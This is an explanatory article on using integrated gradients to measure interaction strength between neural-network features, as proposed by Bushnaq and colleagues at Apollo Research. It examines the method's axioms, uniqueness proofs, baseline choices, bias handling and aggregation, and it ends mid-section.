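# Integrated gradients as a measure of how strongly neural network features interact: the case made by Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues

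## What did the authors want to measure, and how do integrated gradients measure it?

Integrated gradients is a method for dividing the value of a mathematical function among its input variables. Machine learning researchers know it best as a way to work out which parts of an input, such as which pixels of a photograph, led a neural network to its answer. In May 2024, Lucius Bushnaq, Jake Mendel, Kaarel Hänni and Stefan Heimersheim argued for also using it inside the network, to measure how strongly one internal variable influences another. They made the case in *Interpretability*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. The post came out of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research's work on interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute what they compute. Their claim was modest, and the subtitle describes integrated gradients as "a decent attribution method". An attribution is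 a number for how much of a target's value to credit to one source.

### Layers, features and gradients

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces on a given input is called its activation. A list of d numbers is also a point in a d-dimensional space, so we can speak of directions in that space. A typical layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero.

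Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that neurons, the individual numbers in each layer's list, are rarely interpretable. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a layer's activation space, and treat each one as a variable of the computation. The value of a feature on a given input is how far the activation extends along its direction. A basis is a set of directions that serves as coordinates for a layer, and researchers can choose a basis other than the one given by the neurons.

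Gradients and ablation are two common tools for studying influence. The gradient of a target with respect to a source is the rate at which the target changes when the source changes slightly and the other sources stay fixed. It describes the slope at one point only. Ablation is a cruder method that involves setting the source to zero or some other reference value, rerunning the rest of the computation and recording what changes.

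### The question and its purpose

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to measure how much each feature in an earlier layer (a source) contributes to the value of a feature in a later layer (the target). This is simple when the target is a linear function of the sources. If the target is 3z₁ + 2z₂, and the sources have the values 1 and 4, they contribute 3 and 8, which add up to the target's value of 11. But layers of a network are not linear in general, so the effect of one source can depend on the values of the others. They wanted a measure that would still work in this case and "that isn't vulnerable to common and simple counterexamples".

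In a reply to a reader beneath the post, Apollo Research explained that the aim was a single number for judging whether an interaction is "strong" or "weak", not a description of what the interaction computes. A large attribution from one feature to another therefore doesn't show whether the first switches the second on, scales it or combines with a third.

What the strengths were for was finding modules, groups of features that interact a good deal with one another and little with the rest of the network. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, drew a network as an interaction graph. Its nodes are features, and its edges carry the strengths of interaction between features in adjacent layers. They then searched the graph for clusters. (The Local Interaction Basis, or LIB, is their method for choosing a basis in which features of adjacent layers interact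 sparsely.)

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) gave the reason to expect modules in a companion theory paper, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argued that when two parts of a network hardly interact, there are more ways to change the parameters inside each part without changing what the network does, and that training is biased towards solutions whose parameters can vary in this way. The argument assumed all else was equal, and they conceded that real networks might have no good modular solutions.

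The same paper explains why the measure should give a strength rather than a plain yes or no. Influence in a real network comes in degrees, and by the authors' rough estimate, connections between two modules add up on a logarithmic scale. If anything weaker than 0.01 counts as no connection, two separate links of strength 0.1 tie the modules together about as much as one link of strength 1. On this scale, getting a strength wrong by a factor of two matters little, but returning zero for an important connection is a serious error because it removes that edge from the graph.

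Bushnaq and colleagues cite the post under the four names given above, and their contribution statement credits Hänni, then at Cadenza Labs, with first proposing integrated gradients for the project. According to the post's acknowledgements, Dan Braun, Nix Goldowsky-Dill and Heimersheim implemented the method, and Avery Griffin, Marius Hobbhahn and Jörn Stöhler ran earlier experiments.

### Where the simple measures fail

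Both tools described above can be used for attribution. Gradient times activation multiplies the gradient at the actual activation by the source's value. Alternatively, one can ablate each source in turn and take the resulting drop in the target as that source's share. On a linear function, both methods give the same, intuitive result.

Now suppose the target is F(z₁, z₂) = min(z₁ + z₂, 1), which adds the two sources and caps the sum at 1. If both sources have the value 1, their sum is 2, so a small change to either one leaves the target at 1. The gradient is zero, and gradient times activation gives 0 for each source. Ablation also gives 0 for each, because when either source is set to zero, the other still brings the sum to 1. Both methods assign no influence to either source, even though the target would be 0 if both sources were zero.

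A tiny network with one ReLU can compute this function, since min(z₁ + z₂, 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − z₁ − z₂). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) drew essentially the same network in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* and called the problem saturation. This kind of redundancy, where either of two sources is enough to produce the effect, is also a familiar problem in everyday talk about causes.

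### A rule for sharing costs

Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) addressed an economic version of this problem in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*. They considered how to divide the bill for a service bought in bulk among many small users, with rates that are fair and together cover the whole bill. If the supplier gives volume discounts, the last minute of calls costs less than the first, so charging every minute at the price of the last leaves part of the bill unpaid. Charging at the final marginal cost is the economic counterpart of gradient times activation, and it fails for the same reason.

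Billera and his co-authors took their solution from the theory of games with very many small players, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley had set out in 1974. To apply the cost-sharing rule now named after Aumann and Shapley, we imagine total demand growing from zero to its actual level while the mix of users stays constant. At each stage, we calculate each user's marginal cost, which is how much the total cost would rise per unit of extra demand from that user. The user's rate is the average of these marginal costs, and the user's share of the total cost is that rate times the quantity used.

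Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied the rule to neural networks and called it integrated gradients. They replaced the cost with the network's output and the users with the pixels or words of the input. They reasoned that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, so the method needs a starting point that represents the cause's absence. This starting point, called the baseline, need not be zero. For images, they used a black picture.

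Integrated gradients come from the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method of 1974, though Apollo Research mistakenly says that Friedman (2004) originally proposed them in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*. Friedman's abstract lists Aumann-Shapley among the common cost-sharing methods, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, describe integrated gradients as an import of the 1974 method. Friedman proved a theorem about the wider family of path methods, which add up gradients along some route from baseline to actual value. That theorem is part of the case for preferring the straight route.

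### The formula

For two layers of a network, and for one input x, the attribution from source feature j to target feature i is

Aᵢⱼ(x) = (fⱼ(x) − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ (∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ)(z(α)) dα, with z(α) = b + α(f(x) − b).

Here f(x) is the activation of the earlier layer on the input x, and fⱼ(x) is the value of source feature j within it. The baseline activation is b, with bⱼ as its value for the same feature. The function Fᵢ maps any activation z of the earlier layer to the value of target feature i. As α goes from 0 to 1, z(α) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual activation. ∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ is the gradient of the target with respect to source j, and the integral is its average over that line. The formula multiplies this average by the source's change from its baseline value to its actual value.

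The authors print a shorter version, in which the factor in front is fⱼ(x) alone. They explain in a footnote that they measure activations from the baseline, so bⱼ has already been subtracted. The short formula gives wrong answers for raw activations with a nonzero baseline, because the factor has to be fⱼ(x) − bⱼ, the distance zⱼ moves as α goes from 0 to 1.

In the saturated example, with the baseline at (0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, α). While α is below 0.5, the sum of the sources is below 1 and F rises one for one with each source, so the gradient for each is 1. Once α passes 0.5, the gradient is 0. The average gradient along the line is 0.5, and since each source changes by 1, each receives 0.5. The two shares add up to 1, the full value of F. For any smooth function and any baseline, the shares sum to the change in F between the two ends of the line, a property called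 completeness.

Other activations of the same function show where the methods differ. In each pair below, the first number is z₁'s share and the second is z₂'s.

| Activation (z₁, z₂) | Value of F | Gradient times activation | Ablation of each source alone | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
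| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Below the ceiling nothing separates them. Above it, only integrated gradients credit both sources.

The result in this example depends on treating the ceiling of 1 as a fixed part of F. If we instead treat the ceiling as a third source, z₃, that also grows from 0 to 1 along the line, the function becomes min(z₁ + z₂, z₃). The sum z₁ + z₂ then stays above the ceiling all the way, so z₃ gets all the credit. Shrikumar and colleagues agreed that integrated gradients deal with saturation, but warned that the method can still mislead badly in other cases.

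### From inputs to hidden layers

Kedar Dhamdhere, Mukund Sundararajan and Qiqi Yan extended integrated gradients from network inputs to hidden neurons in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), under the name conductance. They moved the network's input along a straight line from a baseline input and added up the part of the gradient that flows through a given neuron. Later that year, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that conductance amounts to a path method on the hidden layer itself. The step from inputs to internal features is therefore older than Apollo Research suggests. Apollo describes it as very recent, citing Marks and colleagues and unpublished work from 2022 at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

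The post uses a different path, however. As the input moves along its straight line, the hidden activation generally traces a curve. Bushnaq and his co-authors instead draw a straight line in the hidden layer's space, so the calculation doesn't depend on the layers before it. But the points along that line are blends of two activations, and there may be no input that would make the network produce them.

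Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje also tested how well attributions predict the effect of ablating neurons in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They took the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations were furthest from their values on an all-black image, reset them to those reference values, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' attributions. In the first layer they examined, their version of integrated gradients had a mean absolute error of about 458, compared with about 457 for the gradient at the actual activation multiplied by the difference from the reference. In the second layer, both errors were roughly 255. Averaging gradients along a path therefore predicted the effect of ablation no better than using a single gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues cautioned against generalising from this result, because saturation can make the single gradient misleading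 in other cases.

Marks and colleagues benefited more from integrated gradients. They studied which features of a small language model, Pythia-70M, drive choices such as that between "is" and "are" after a given subject. They measured how much the model's preference changes when a feature's value is replaced with its value on a contrasting sentence, or with zero. Doing this separately for every feature is slow, so they estimated the changes from gradients. An estimate from a single gradient was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest parts of the network. Integrated gradients improved the accuracy there considerably by sampling the gradient at ten points along the line between the original and replacement values.

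Marks and colleagues, then, treat the effect of ablation (in this broad sense) as the correct answer and use integrated gradients to approximate it with less computation. Bushnaq and his co-authors instead want the attribution itself, as a fair division of the target's value. These two aims can conflict. At (1, 1) in the saturated example, the single gradient exactly predicts the effect of ablating one source, while integrated gradients are off by 0.5.

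## Do the authors' five requirements single out integrated gradients?

In a post, Apollo Research defended integrated gradients as a fair way to divide credit by listing five requirements for an attribution method and arguing that no other method meets them all. Bushnaq and colleagues then gave this uniqueness as their reason for using integrated gradients in the Local Interaction Basis project. The argument needs two assumptions that the post doesn't state. One limits when a source can receive negative credit, and the other fixes how a method carries over from one set of coordinates to another. With both assumptions, the conclusion follows, but only for readers who accept completeness as a requirement, and one reader of the post didn't accept it.

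### The requirements

In the table, b is the baseline as before, a is the actual activation, and Aⱼ(F) is the credit that source j receives when F is the target. The coordinates u₁, u₂ and so on have unit length and are mutually perpendicular, and u₁ points from b to a.

| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | If F(z) = G(z) for all z, then Aⱼ(F) = Aⱼ(G) |
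| Completeness | The attributions add up to the target's change from its baseline value | Σⱼ Aⱼ(F) = F(a) − F(b) |
| Sensitivity | A source that the target doesn't depend on gets zero | If F never varies with zⱼ, then Aⱼ(F) = 0 |
| Linearity | A weighted sum of functions gets the weighted sum of their attributions | Aⱼ(pF + qG) = pAⱼ(F) + qAⱼ(G) |
| Consistency under coordinate transformations | If one axis points from the baseline to the activation, that axis gets all the credit | A(u₁) = F(a) − F(b), and A(uₖ) = 0 for k > 1 |

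Implementation invariance does little to single out integrated gradients. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum pointed out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that any method defined on functions satisfies it automatically, since two networks with the same function then count as the same object. The requirement matters for methods that use a network's internal wiring, such as DeepLIFT, the alternative that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed in 2017. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT violates it.

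Completeness rules out far more alternatives. Ablating one source at a time meets all the other requirements. It even passes the coordinate test, because u₂, u₃ and the rest are already at their baseline values, so resetting them changes nothing. But the shares it assigns needn't add up to the target's total change. If the target is z₁z₂ and both sources equal 1, ablating either one removes the whole value of 1, so the two shares sum to 2. In the saturated example they summed to 0. Gradient times activation also fails only completeness. Completeness is therefore the main formal reason to prefer integrated gradients to these simpler methods.

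### What the first four leave open

The product z₁z₂ also shows why Apollo Research needed a fifth requirement. Moving from the baseline (0, 0) to the activation (1, 1) raises the target from 0 to 1, so there is a total credit of 1 to divide. If we raise z₁ first, the target stays at 0 and z₁ gets no credit. Raising z₂ then takes the target from 0 to 1, so z₂ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, z₁ gets all of it. Along the straight line, z₁ and z₂ rise together, the gradient for each is α, and its average is 0.5, so each gets 0.5.

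All three calculations are path methods. For a path γ(t) that runs from b at t = 0 to a at t = 1, the credit for source j is

Aⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂zⱼ)(γ(t)) γⱼ′(t) dt.

To calculate the credit for source j, we multiply its gradient by the distance it moves at each small step along the path, then add up the results. The credits for all the sources add up to the total change in F whichever path we take, so every path method satisfies completeness. Every path method also satisfies implementation invariance, sensitivity and linearity.

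Averages of path methods also meet the five requirements. The best known is the Shapley value, which switches sources from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over all possible orders. It agrees with integrated gradients for the product at (1, 1), but the two often differ. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the example of min(z₁, z₂) at (1, 3), with baseline zero. Along the straight line z₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients assign it the entire value of 1, while the Shapley value assigns 0.5 to each source. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer to the other seemed "somewhat subjective".

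The example is awkward for Apollo Research's purpose because the target would fall to 0 without z₂, yet integrated gradients give z₂ no credit on this input. If z₂ were the larger number on every input, the interaction graph would have no edge from z₂ to the target.

Sundararajan and colleagues tried to settle the choice of path by requiring symmetry, which means that two sources get equal credit if they have equal values and equal baselines and swapping them never changes the target. They claimed that the straight line is the only single path that satisfies symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe counterexamples from Lerma and Lucas (2021), in which a path is straight when the sources are equal and bends when they aren't. The Shapley value is also symmetric, but it averages over many paths.

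### Why coordinates matter

Apollo Research instead argued that the hidden layers of a network have no obviously privileged basis, so any structure that matters for the computation should be there whichever coordinates we use. (A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons' directions some special status, but the project aimed to find better ones.) The linearity requirement already handles changes of coordinates in the target layer, where each new feature is a weighted sum of old ones. The consistency requirement is meant to do the same for the source layer.

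The reasoning is that if u₁ points from the baseline to the activation, the activation has no component in any perpendicular direction, so those directions can't have influenced anything. Apollo Research also worried that badly behaved methods take the network away from its usual activations. For instance, if z₁ and z₂ always have the same value in practice, the path that moves z₁ first passes through (1, 0), a combination the network never produces.

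Integrated gradients pass because only u₁ changes along the straight line, so only u₁ receives credit. Apollo Research acknowledged an odd consequence in the comments, which is that on a single input, the only relevant direction is always the direction of the activation itself. Taken literally, this would make every activation its own feature, so they looked for directions that the network reuses across many inputs.

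### The proof sketch

To show that only the straight line passes, the post uses a specially chosen target. In the rotated coordinates it is, up to a constant,

F = u₁ exp(−c·r²),

where u₁ is the distance travelled in the direction of the activation, r is the distance from the straight line, and c is a positive number. On the line, r is zero and F simply equals u₁. Away from the line, F shrinks towards zero.

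Write |a − b| for the length of the line. Any path from b to a has this total credit to divide, because F equals 0 at the start and |a − b| at the end. The share that goes to u₁ is the integral of exp(−c·r²) along the path with respect to u₁, and everything else leaks to the perpendicular directions:

leak = |a − b| − ∫ exp(−c·r²) du₁.

The post states that this leak is positive for every bent path but doesn't work through why. The leak is positive because the paths must be monotone, meaning that each source moves only towards its final value, so u₁ never decreases. The exponential is at most 1 and equals 1 only on the line, so the integral is less than |a − b| whenever the path leaves the line.

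When c = 1, the path from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (1, 1) gives u₁ a credit of about 0.605 on each leg, or 1.210 in total. The line has length √2, about 1.414, so about 0.204 leaks. The mirror path through (0, 1) leaks the same amount. Positive leaks can't cancel, so no average with positive weights removes them. This excludes the Shapley value as well as the single bent paths.

The target has to be unusual. The product z₁z₂ clearly separated the paths in the original coordinates, but in the rotated ones it equals (u₁² − u₂²)/2. Since u₂ starts and ends at zero, its net credit is zero on every path, so the product gives the same credit on a bent path as on a straight one.

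### Repairing the argument

On monotone paths, the attributions to the perpendicular directions never have a negative sum here, but a single one can be negative. Apollo Research wrote in the sketch that none can be, an error that is easy to fix. For example, in three dimensions with c = 10, a path can go from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) by changing one source at a time, in order. The attribution is then about −0.13 for the perpendicular direction along (1, −1, 0) and about 1.46 for the one along (1, 1, −2). The proof still works because it only requires their sum to be positive.

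A more serious gap concerns what it means to change coordinates. Suppose we rotate the axes so that both endpoints of the path lie on one axis, then choose a new monotone path in those coordinates. The other coordinates start and end at zero, and a monotone path can't leave zero and come back, so the new path is straight, however bent the old one was. Read literally, the consistency requirement therefore excludes no monotone path method. The Shapley value also satisfies the requirement if we recalculate the value in the rotated basis.

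The proof works only if the method keeps the same geometric path when the coordinates change. This is a strong additional assumption, though a reasonable one, since the path through activation space shouldn't depend on how we label the points. If the same path must be monotone in every basis, it has to be straight, and the exponential target becomes unnecessary.

The remaining gap is in the step from the first four requirements to path methods, for which the post relies on Friedman's 2004 theorem. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that earlier papers had applied this theorem to neural networks too quickly. Friedman studied smooth cost functions that never fall as demand rises, with a baseline of zero and no negative cost shares. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, ReLUs make it non-smooth, the baseline can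 be nonzero, and attributions can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues concluded that the uniqueness claim doesn't hold under these conditions.

It is easy to build a method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity, linearity and implementation invariance but gives misleading attributions. One such method doubles the attributions from the path that moves z₂ first and subtracts those from the path that moves z₁ first. For z₁z₂ at (1, 1), it gives 2 to z₁ and −1 to z₂, although raising z₂ never lowers the target.

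Lundstrom and colleagues excluded such methods with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no source may receive negative credit if the target never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the activation. They proved that any method satisfying this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity must be an average over monotone paths. The result holds for analytic functions, a class of smooth functions, and extends to ReLU networks wherever the attributions exist. They don't exist for max(z₁, z₂) at (1, 1), for example, because the straight line from the baseline runs along the kink, where the gradients are undefined.

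Apollo Research's proof also needs this axiom. Without it, one could add an L-shaped path to the straight line and subtract the L-shaped path's mirror image. The leaks from the two L-shaped paths would then cancel on the exponential target. Other targets would rule out this combination, but the proof sketch doesn't use them.

### Other routes to the straight line

In work first released in 2023, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn gave four sound proofs that integrated gradients are the only method to satisfy a given set of axioms. None uses rotations. One combines symmetry with invariance to units, so that converting a source from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves its credit unchanged, but this proof applies only to methods that use a single monotone path. Another compares sources by their gradients: if the target's gradient with respect to one source is never above its gradient with respect to another,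 the first source may not receive more credit per unit of change. A third starts from products of powers, such as z₁¹⁰⁰z₂. Integrated gradients give z₁ 100/101 of the credit for this product, in proportion to the exponents, whereas the Shapley value splits the credit equally.

The remaining proof fits Apollo Research's use best. It replaces symmetry with proportionality, which requires each source's credit to be proportional to its value when the target depends only on the sum of the sources. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conceded that this looks more natural for investors sharing a return than for inputs to a network. But a neuron typically applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Once we rescale each source by its weight, proportionality means that each source gets credit in proportion to how much it adds to that sum. In the saturated example at (1, 0.5), integrated gradients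 meet this requirement, with credits of 0.67 and 0.33, while the Shapley value gives 0.75 and 0.25.

Even with four proofs, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn thought it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method. They expected other desirable properties to favour other methods in other settings.

### The dispute over completeness

All but one of these proofs assume completeness, and the exception, based on products of powers, builds in the same total through the way it shares out each product. A commenter on the post rejected completeness. The commenter was "pretty skeptical about integrated gradients", while stressing that this view was tentative, and argued that we shouldn't care about the derivative at the baseline, whether the baseline is zero or the mean. The commenter also argued that we neither need nor want completeness and should accept that no sensible method has it. They thought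 the same of attribution in general, including in decision making.

The person who replied, apparently one of the post's authors, asked whether this scepticism extended to traditional Shapley values in games where players form coalitions. To them, completeness seemed desirable there too, because attributions should be properly normalised and unbounded numbers didn't seem to be attributions at all. But they were tentative, and noted that the post's title didn't call integrated gradients "the correct attribution method".

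The complaint about the baseline is partly justified. Integrated gradients give points near the baseline as much weight as points near the actual activation, though they don't rely on the baseline alone. In the saturated example, all the credit comes from the first half of the line, so the method's success there depends on the gradients that the reader considered irrelevant.

The defence is weaker than it sounds, because completeness fixes the sum of the attributions without bounding any one of them. If the target is 100z₁ − 99z₂ and both sources equal 1, the attributions are 100 and −99, which add up to 1. Completeness does guarantee that the attributions can't all be zero when the target has changed. That is valuable for the project, which aims to avoid missing edges, but a much weaker rule would guarantee the same thing. The project's way of averaging over inputs doesn't preserve completeness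 anyway.

### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) made a formal case against methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. They considered a user who sees only a source's attribution and wants to know how a small change in that source from its present value would affect the model's behavior, for example whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same. They proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing.

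We can see why with a single source that moves from 0 to 1. Completeness fixes its credit as F(1) − F(0), whatever happens in between. Suppose one function rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. The source gets a credit of 1 in both cases, but increasing it further raises the first function and lowers the second. Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally that, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, a flexible enough class of models contains one that has both. The plain gradient correctly predicts whether a small enough increase in the source raises or lowers the function.

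They also tested networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and varied individual inputs by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP almost always performed about as well as random guessing. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary.

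These results apply only partly to Apollo Research's use. The theorem requires a class of functions that can take any shape near the activation and vary freely elsewhere. A single neuron that applies a ReLU to a weighted sum is far too simple for that. Its attributions show whether each source pushes its output up or down, but not whether the source still has any effect at the actual activation. A target feature that mixes many neurons is more flexible, so the warning applies more strongly to it.

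The theorem also doesn't cover what Apollo Research wanted to measure, which was the strength of an interaction over the whole distance from the baseline. It covers only changes too small to reach a single fixed baseline, and it concerns one attribution on one input, whereas the project combined attributions from many inputs. In the example with a single source, knowing the credit at every activation would reveal the whole function, but averaging over inputs would lose much of that information.

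The warning applies most directly when researchers use attributions to predict the effect of an intervention. Bushnaq and colleagues did this when they ranked edges by attribution and ablated the smallest first, assuming that a small attribution marks an unimportant interaction. That assumption can fail on a given input. For min(z₁, z₂) at (1, 3), z₂ has an attribution of zero, but ablating it removes the target's entire value.

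## What choices did using the method require, and what did the tests show?

To build an interaction graph, Apollo Research needed a baseline for every layer and a way to combine attributions from many inputs into one number for each edge. They chose both largely for convenience. The choice of baseline had the awkward effect of making integrated gradients identical to gradient times activation in layers with ReLUs.

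### Choosing a baseline

Ideally, feeding one layer's baseline into the next layer produces the next layer's baseline. By completeness, the attributions to a feature add up to its change from its value when the earlier layer is at its baseline. If we measure the same feature from a different starting value when it becomes a source, the total attributed to it no longer equals the amount it contributes to the next step.

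Apollo Research considered zero and the dataset mean as baselines, but found that with either choice, one layer's baseline does not generally produce the next layer's. A sigmoid, a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1, turns 0 into 0.5. Most layers add a constant, called a bias, to each weighted sum, which also moves the result away from zero. The mean has a different problem. If a neuron's weighted sum is −1 on half of the inputs and 1 on the other half, its mean is 0, which a ReLU leaves at 0. But the ReLU's outputs are 0 and 1, so their mean is 0.5.

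We can make the baselines consistent with each other by choosing one only for the network's input and letting the network compute the rest. Conductance, the 2018 extension of integrated gradients to hidden neurons, works this way, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls it "arguably the most principled" way to apply the method to a network's internals. But we still have to choose the baseline input, and the attributions then depend on all the earlier layers, a dependence that Apollo Research's version avoids. Apollo Research admitted they had no principled way to pick a baseline.

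With any single baseline, the method also gives no credit to an input whose value equals the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. If the baseline is zero, a blood sugar of zero gets no credit, although such a level would be fatal. One remedy is to average the attributions over many baselines drawn from a distribution, but then we have to choose the distribution. Inside a network, the same problem affects any later feature that responds to the absence of an earlier one. It does less harm over a whole dataset, because the earlier feature still gets credit on inputs where it is present.

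### What happens to the bias

Bushnaq and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by giving each layer's activation an extra entry that always equals 1 and turning each bias into the weight on that entry. With ReLUs, an activation of all zeros then produces all zeros in the next layer, so zero becomes a consistent baseline. According to the readme for the project's code, *rib (LIB)*, the integrated gradients calculation requires this step.

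The difficulty is that the extra entry now also starts from zero, although it equals 1 on every real input. To see what follows, take a target neuron

Fᵢ(z) = ReLU(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼzⱼ),

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight on source j and the sum includes the extra entry. The line from the baseline to the actual activation f(x) consists of the points αf(x). At each of them, the weighted sum is α times its final value, so it keeps the same sign all the way. If the neuron is on at the end of the line, it was on throughout and the gradient was always Wᵢⱼ. If the neuron is off, the gradient was always zero. Either way, the average gradient equals the gradient at the actual activation, and the attribution is

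Aᵢⱼ(x) = fⱼ(x) × (∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ)(f(x)),

which is gradient times activation. The same is true of any target feature that is a weighted sum of such neurons.

Bushnaq and colleagues used this shortcut to save computing time. Their statement that it holds for activation functions that act on each neuron separately is too broad, because a sigmoid is such a function and its gradient changes along the line. They also used the shortcut for GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU in GPT2-small, and found that it was a good approximation. Its accuracy for a single neuron depends on the weighted sum. The table gives the gradient as a multiple of the weight Wᵢⱼ.

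| Weighted sum | Average gradient along the line | Gradient at the actual activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| −1 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| −2 | 0.02 | −0.09 |

The shortcut is accurate when the neuron is strongly active. When the sum is negative, it can give the wrong sign, but the values there are small, and the project discarded signs anyway.

The loss is more serious in the saturated example, where integrated gradients had looked better than the simpler methods. The network for min(z₁ + z₂, 1) computes 1 − ReLU(1 − z₁ − z₂), where both 1s are biases. Folding turns them into a third source that grows from zero, so the output's upper limit rises along with z₁ and z₂. At (1, 1), integrated gradients therefore attributes the whole output to the bias and none of it to z₁ or z₂.

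If the bias had stayed at 1, the ReLU's output would have fallen from 1 to 0 as the sources grew, and integrated gradients would have divided that decrease among them. Because the bias starts at zero instead, the output is 0 at both ends of the line. Completeness still holds, but only because the bias is assigned whatever credit the other sources don't receive.

### Combining many inputs

One reader of the post suggested that tools for single inputs might be more useful than averages over a dataset, because they keep more detail and help with debugging and finding exceptions. Apollo Research accepted that averaging loses information about what an interaction computes, but argued that it doesn't have to lose information about how strong the interaction is. They also argued that finding which directions a network reuses requires a dataset.

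Simply adding up the attributions doesn't work, because they can cancel. If a source has an attribution of +3 on one input and −3 on another, the sum is zero, even though the source matters on both. Apollo Research first tried applying the definition of integrated gradients to a measure of the target's size over the whole dataset, but they found counterexamples to that as well, including some with the same kind of cancellation. They settled on the root mean square: square each attribution, average the squares and take the square root. For +3 and −3, this gives 3. (The formula in the post leaves out the division by the number of inputs, which would make it 4.2, but the LIB paper includes it.)

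Taking root mean squares over inputs loses completeness, so the edges still rank the sources sensibly but are no longer shares of the target. Suppose the target is z₁ + z₂, and the sources are 3 and −2 on one input and −3 and 2 on another. The target is then 1 and −1, with a root mean square of 1, while the sources have root mean squares of 3 and 2, which add up to 5.

Squaring gives extra weight to rare but strong interactions. An attribution that is 1 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest has a root mean square of 0.01 but an average size of 0.0001. Apollo Research argued that rare interactions can stay in the graph if the threshold for a relevant edge is low enough.

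Averaging also corrects much of the error caused by the folded bias. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are each either 0 or 0.8, and all four combinations are equally common. When both are 0.8, the sum exceeds the ceiling of 1 and neither gets credit. But when only z₁ is 0.8, it gets the full 0.8. Its root mean square over the four cases is 0.40, compared with 0.47 if the bias had stayed fixed. If the sum were above the ceiling on every input, both edges would vanish, but the target would never vary, so there would be little to explain. This fits Apollo Research's report that, with a good basis such as LIB, they had found no case where an obviously important source averaged zero.

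Some cancellation remains in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its attention layers move information between positions in that sequence. To calculate an edge, Bushnaq and colleagues added up a source feature's attributions from all positions to one position of the target, then squared the sum. If the feature's contribution to the target is positive from one token and equally negative from another, the two cancel before the squaring.

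### Computing cost

The post described integrated gradients as computationally efficient compared with ablation, and a reader asked whether they weren't strictly slower. They are slower for a single interaction. Ablation takes one forward pass (one run of the network), whereas integrated gradients need a backward pass, which calculates gradients, at each of several points along the line. Apollo Research argued that integrated gradients are faster for measuring all the interactions between two layers of d features each. By their count, ablation takes d² forward passes and integrated gradients take about d backward passes per point. For GPT2-small, where d is 768, integrated gradients with ten points would take 7,680 backward passes, while ablation would take about 590,000 forward passes.

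The d² figure applies when we want to know how cutting each edge separately would change the network's loss, or measured error. Integrated gradients between adjacent layers instead measure influence on the target features. Ablation can measure this in d passes, because we can ablate one source, run the next layer once and read off the effect on every target. On this fairer comparison, ablation takes less compute than integrated gradients unless the ReLU shortcut applies, in which case the two take similar amounts.

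In a transformer, each position of a target would otherwise need its own gradients, so Bushnaq and colleagues gave each position a random sign, +1 or −1, and took the gradients of the signed sum. The square of the result is correct on average, and they found that one random draw per input was usually accurate enough.

### The Local Interaction Basis

An interaction graph is only as useful as the features used as its nodes. The idea behind LIB came from the companion theory paper, where Bushnaq and colleagues argued that a network's parameters are a poor guide to its computation because many of them can change without affecting what the network does. For example, if two neurons always have the same value, we can raise the weight on one and lower the weight on the other by the same amount without changing the next layer. They called this degeneracy and described three sources of it: linearly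 dependent activations (as in this example), linearly dependent gradients, and ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same inputs.

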